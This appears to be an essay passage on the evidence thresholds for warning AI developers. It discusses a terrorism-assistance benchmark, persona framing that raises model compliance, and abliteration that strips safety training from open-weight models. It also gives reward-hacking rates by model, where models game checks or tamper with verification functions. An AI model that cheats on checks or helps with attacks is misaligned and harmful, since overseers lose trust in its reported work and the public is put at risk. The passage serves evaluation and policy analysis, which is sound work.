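| Private report to one developer | Reproduce the failure and reply | One transcript that people have read and judged genuine |
| Request to check, sent to all developers | Run the enclosed test and report the result | Repeated failures in one dated snapshot, a harmless control, and prompts that others can run |
| Industry-wide warning | Assume that products may fail, and take precautions | Failures on fixed prompts in current models from at least two other developers, with people checking the judge separately for each model |
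| Demand to change products | Fix, restrict or withdraw a product | Failure rates across a defined range of realistic scenarios, confirmation by a second team, and a remedy tested for side effects |

The warning needs more evidence than the 10% threshold implies because a request to check is now available and is less harmful if wrong. A mistaken warning does 0.9 more harm than a mistaken request (1 instead of 0.1), and a correct warning prevents 0.9 more loss (8.1 instead of 7.2). The warning is therefore worth sending in place of the request only when *p* exceeds 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. If a demand prevented the whole loss, it would be worth sending in place of a warning only when *p* exceeded about 82%. When harm is spreading fast and a check would take months, the relevant comparison is again between a warning and silence, and 10% may be enough.

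A high *p* alone doesn't justify a demand, since a failure can occur across developers' models and still be too rare or mild to be worth the remedy. Every notice should list the snapshots tested, set a review date, and explain how a company can show that the notice doesn't apply to it. Without that explanation, a company gains nothing by fixing the problem.

### 132 of 134 models

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July that measures whether models will help terrorists. The London-based non-profit published a larger second edition in October. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 132 of 134 models gave information useful for a mass-casualty attack or for building deadly weapons.

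The 132 combines 81 models that failed the test and 51 that gave useful advice without failing it. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the organisation fails a model if even one of its answers on a mass-casualty subject is complete and specific, or if the model scores under 90 on the 100-point scale. By that standard, 60% of the models failed. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* adds that the organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134. It also reports that 41 models gave at least four answers an attacker could use without further information, and that 24 gave a complete answer to a user who had announced that he was a terrorist. A headline about the same tests could therefore cite 99%, 60%, 31% or 18% of the ranked models, depending on which result it counted.

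The highest figure, 132 models, depends heavily on the number of requests. Each model received 627, and one useful answer was enough for it to be counted. If answers were independent, a model that helped in only 1% of them would have a 99.8% chance of helping at least once. Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marked 1 refusal in 200 as useful advice, about 96% of models that refused every request would still be counted. The figure is best read as 132 separate claims that a model helped at least once, and people need to read the flagged answers before anyone relies on it.

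The 627 requests also appear to be 209 requests, each asked three ways. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* describes more than 200 requests in three rounds, with the user posing as a terrorist, a clandestine operative or a safety researcher. Models gave a usable response in just under 2% of cases when the user posed as a terrorist and in 16.9% when the user posed as a safety researcher.

This comparison is stronger than the headline because the request stayed the same and only the stated purpose changed. In the July pilot, the figure also rose, from 17% to 42%. The drop in the first figure from 17% to under 2% doesn't show that models became safer in three months, because the set of models and the questions had both changed.

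A notice to the industry needs a count by developer, because the 134 models are not independent cases. It also needs to separate products from altered copies. *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's account of the pilot, reports that 23 of its 27 models had open weights and two were copies with their safety training deliberately removed (*abliteration*). In October, all 13 such copies failed. If they are among the 134, excluding them would change 132 of 134 to 119 of 121, and the failure rate from 60% to 56%.

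As a useful equivalent of a placebo, the organisation had software search the web for the same information and compared the results with the models' answers in the pilot. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives topics, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond the public material. The October score measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, but CBS News notes that it doesn't measure whether anyone could act on the answer. The test also needs matching harmless requests, as do the sensitive questions in the ChatGPT study.

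For ordinary models, these results support asking every developer to check whether their model answers questions it would otherwise refuse when a user claims a particular profession. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, put the cost of the benchmark at $500, so a mistaken request would waste very little money. With a breakdown by developer and a human check of the answers, the evidence could support an industry-wide warning.

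The evidence about abliteration already supports a warning to companies that publish weights. Open models share a vulnerability to the technique because anyone who has the weights can find the patterns that produce refusals and cancel them. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 afterward. Enter.co reports that stripped copies now appear on average less than three days after a model's release, compared with more than 24 days in 2024. Waiting months to measure prevalence would make little sense at that speed.

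Besides a warning, the organisation wants hosting sites to keep stripped copies that fail an independent test out of search results and to verify the identity of anyone who wants them. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, told CBS News that some of the recommendations are incompatible with open research and that a stripped model isn't necessarily harmful. His company had used Chinese open models to investigate an attack on its servers after leading closed models refused to help. Mistaken restrictions could hinder this kind of defensive work. Supporters would have to show that restricting these copies stops more attackers than defenders, which a benchmark of refusals doesn't measure.

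### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan, an AI security company, used 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, which is when a model gets a good score on a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the check. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had double-digit rates, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

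Every ranked model has a rate above zero, so the existence claim holds for all of them if the flagged runs are genuine. But a claim that reward hacking is common in leading models would be wrong for at least two companies. The choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest, which would make its average as uncertain as possible, its 95% interval with 25 randomly drawn scenarios would run from about 44% to 82%.

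Seven named developers is a reasonable number for a claim about the industry, and five of them had a model with a rate of at least 10%. But a company's rate may describe only one of its models. Google's result comes from a Flash model, part of its faster, cheaper line, while OpenAI's best result comes from its strongest public model. To compare the companies, readers would also need to know which models Gray Swan used while developing the scenarios.

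The rankings don't extend to other failures. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding about 2% of the time. A notice based on the reward-hacking results should therefore cover only reward hacking and shouldn't call one company's models safer in general.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it is releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't make the rates wrong, and Nvidia's models did badly, but a second team should confirm the rates before anyone uses them against a competitor.

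Every developer, including OpenAI, should get a request to check its models. Gray Swan's report sets a target "very close to 0%" because agents meet such temptations many times a day. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each temptation, independent of the others, it would have about a one-in-three chance of cheating at least once in 50. The five companies with rates of 10% or more should get a stronger notice, with the model's name and a request for a correction or a rebuttal. An industry-wide demand for new training would burden companies that have already reduced the problem. The FDA could not vary its warning by drug in 2004, because its trials were too small to show that any one antidepressant was free of the risk.

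The low scores also weaken the excuse that reward hacking is unavoidable, although they don't show that the same remedy would work elsewhere. Researchers could test the ranking on the different tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), where shortcuts include skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that checks the work. A demand to change the five products would be justified if those models also had high rates of reward hacking on these tasks, under settings registered in advance, and a tested fix lowered the rates without making the models worse at honest work.
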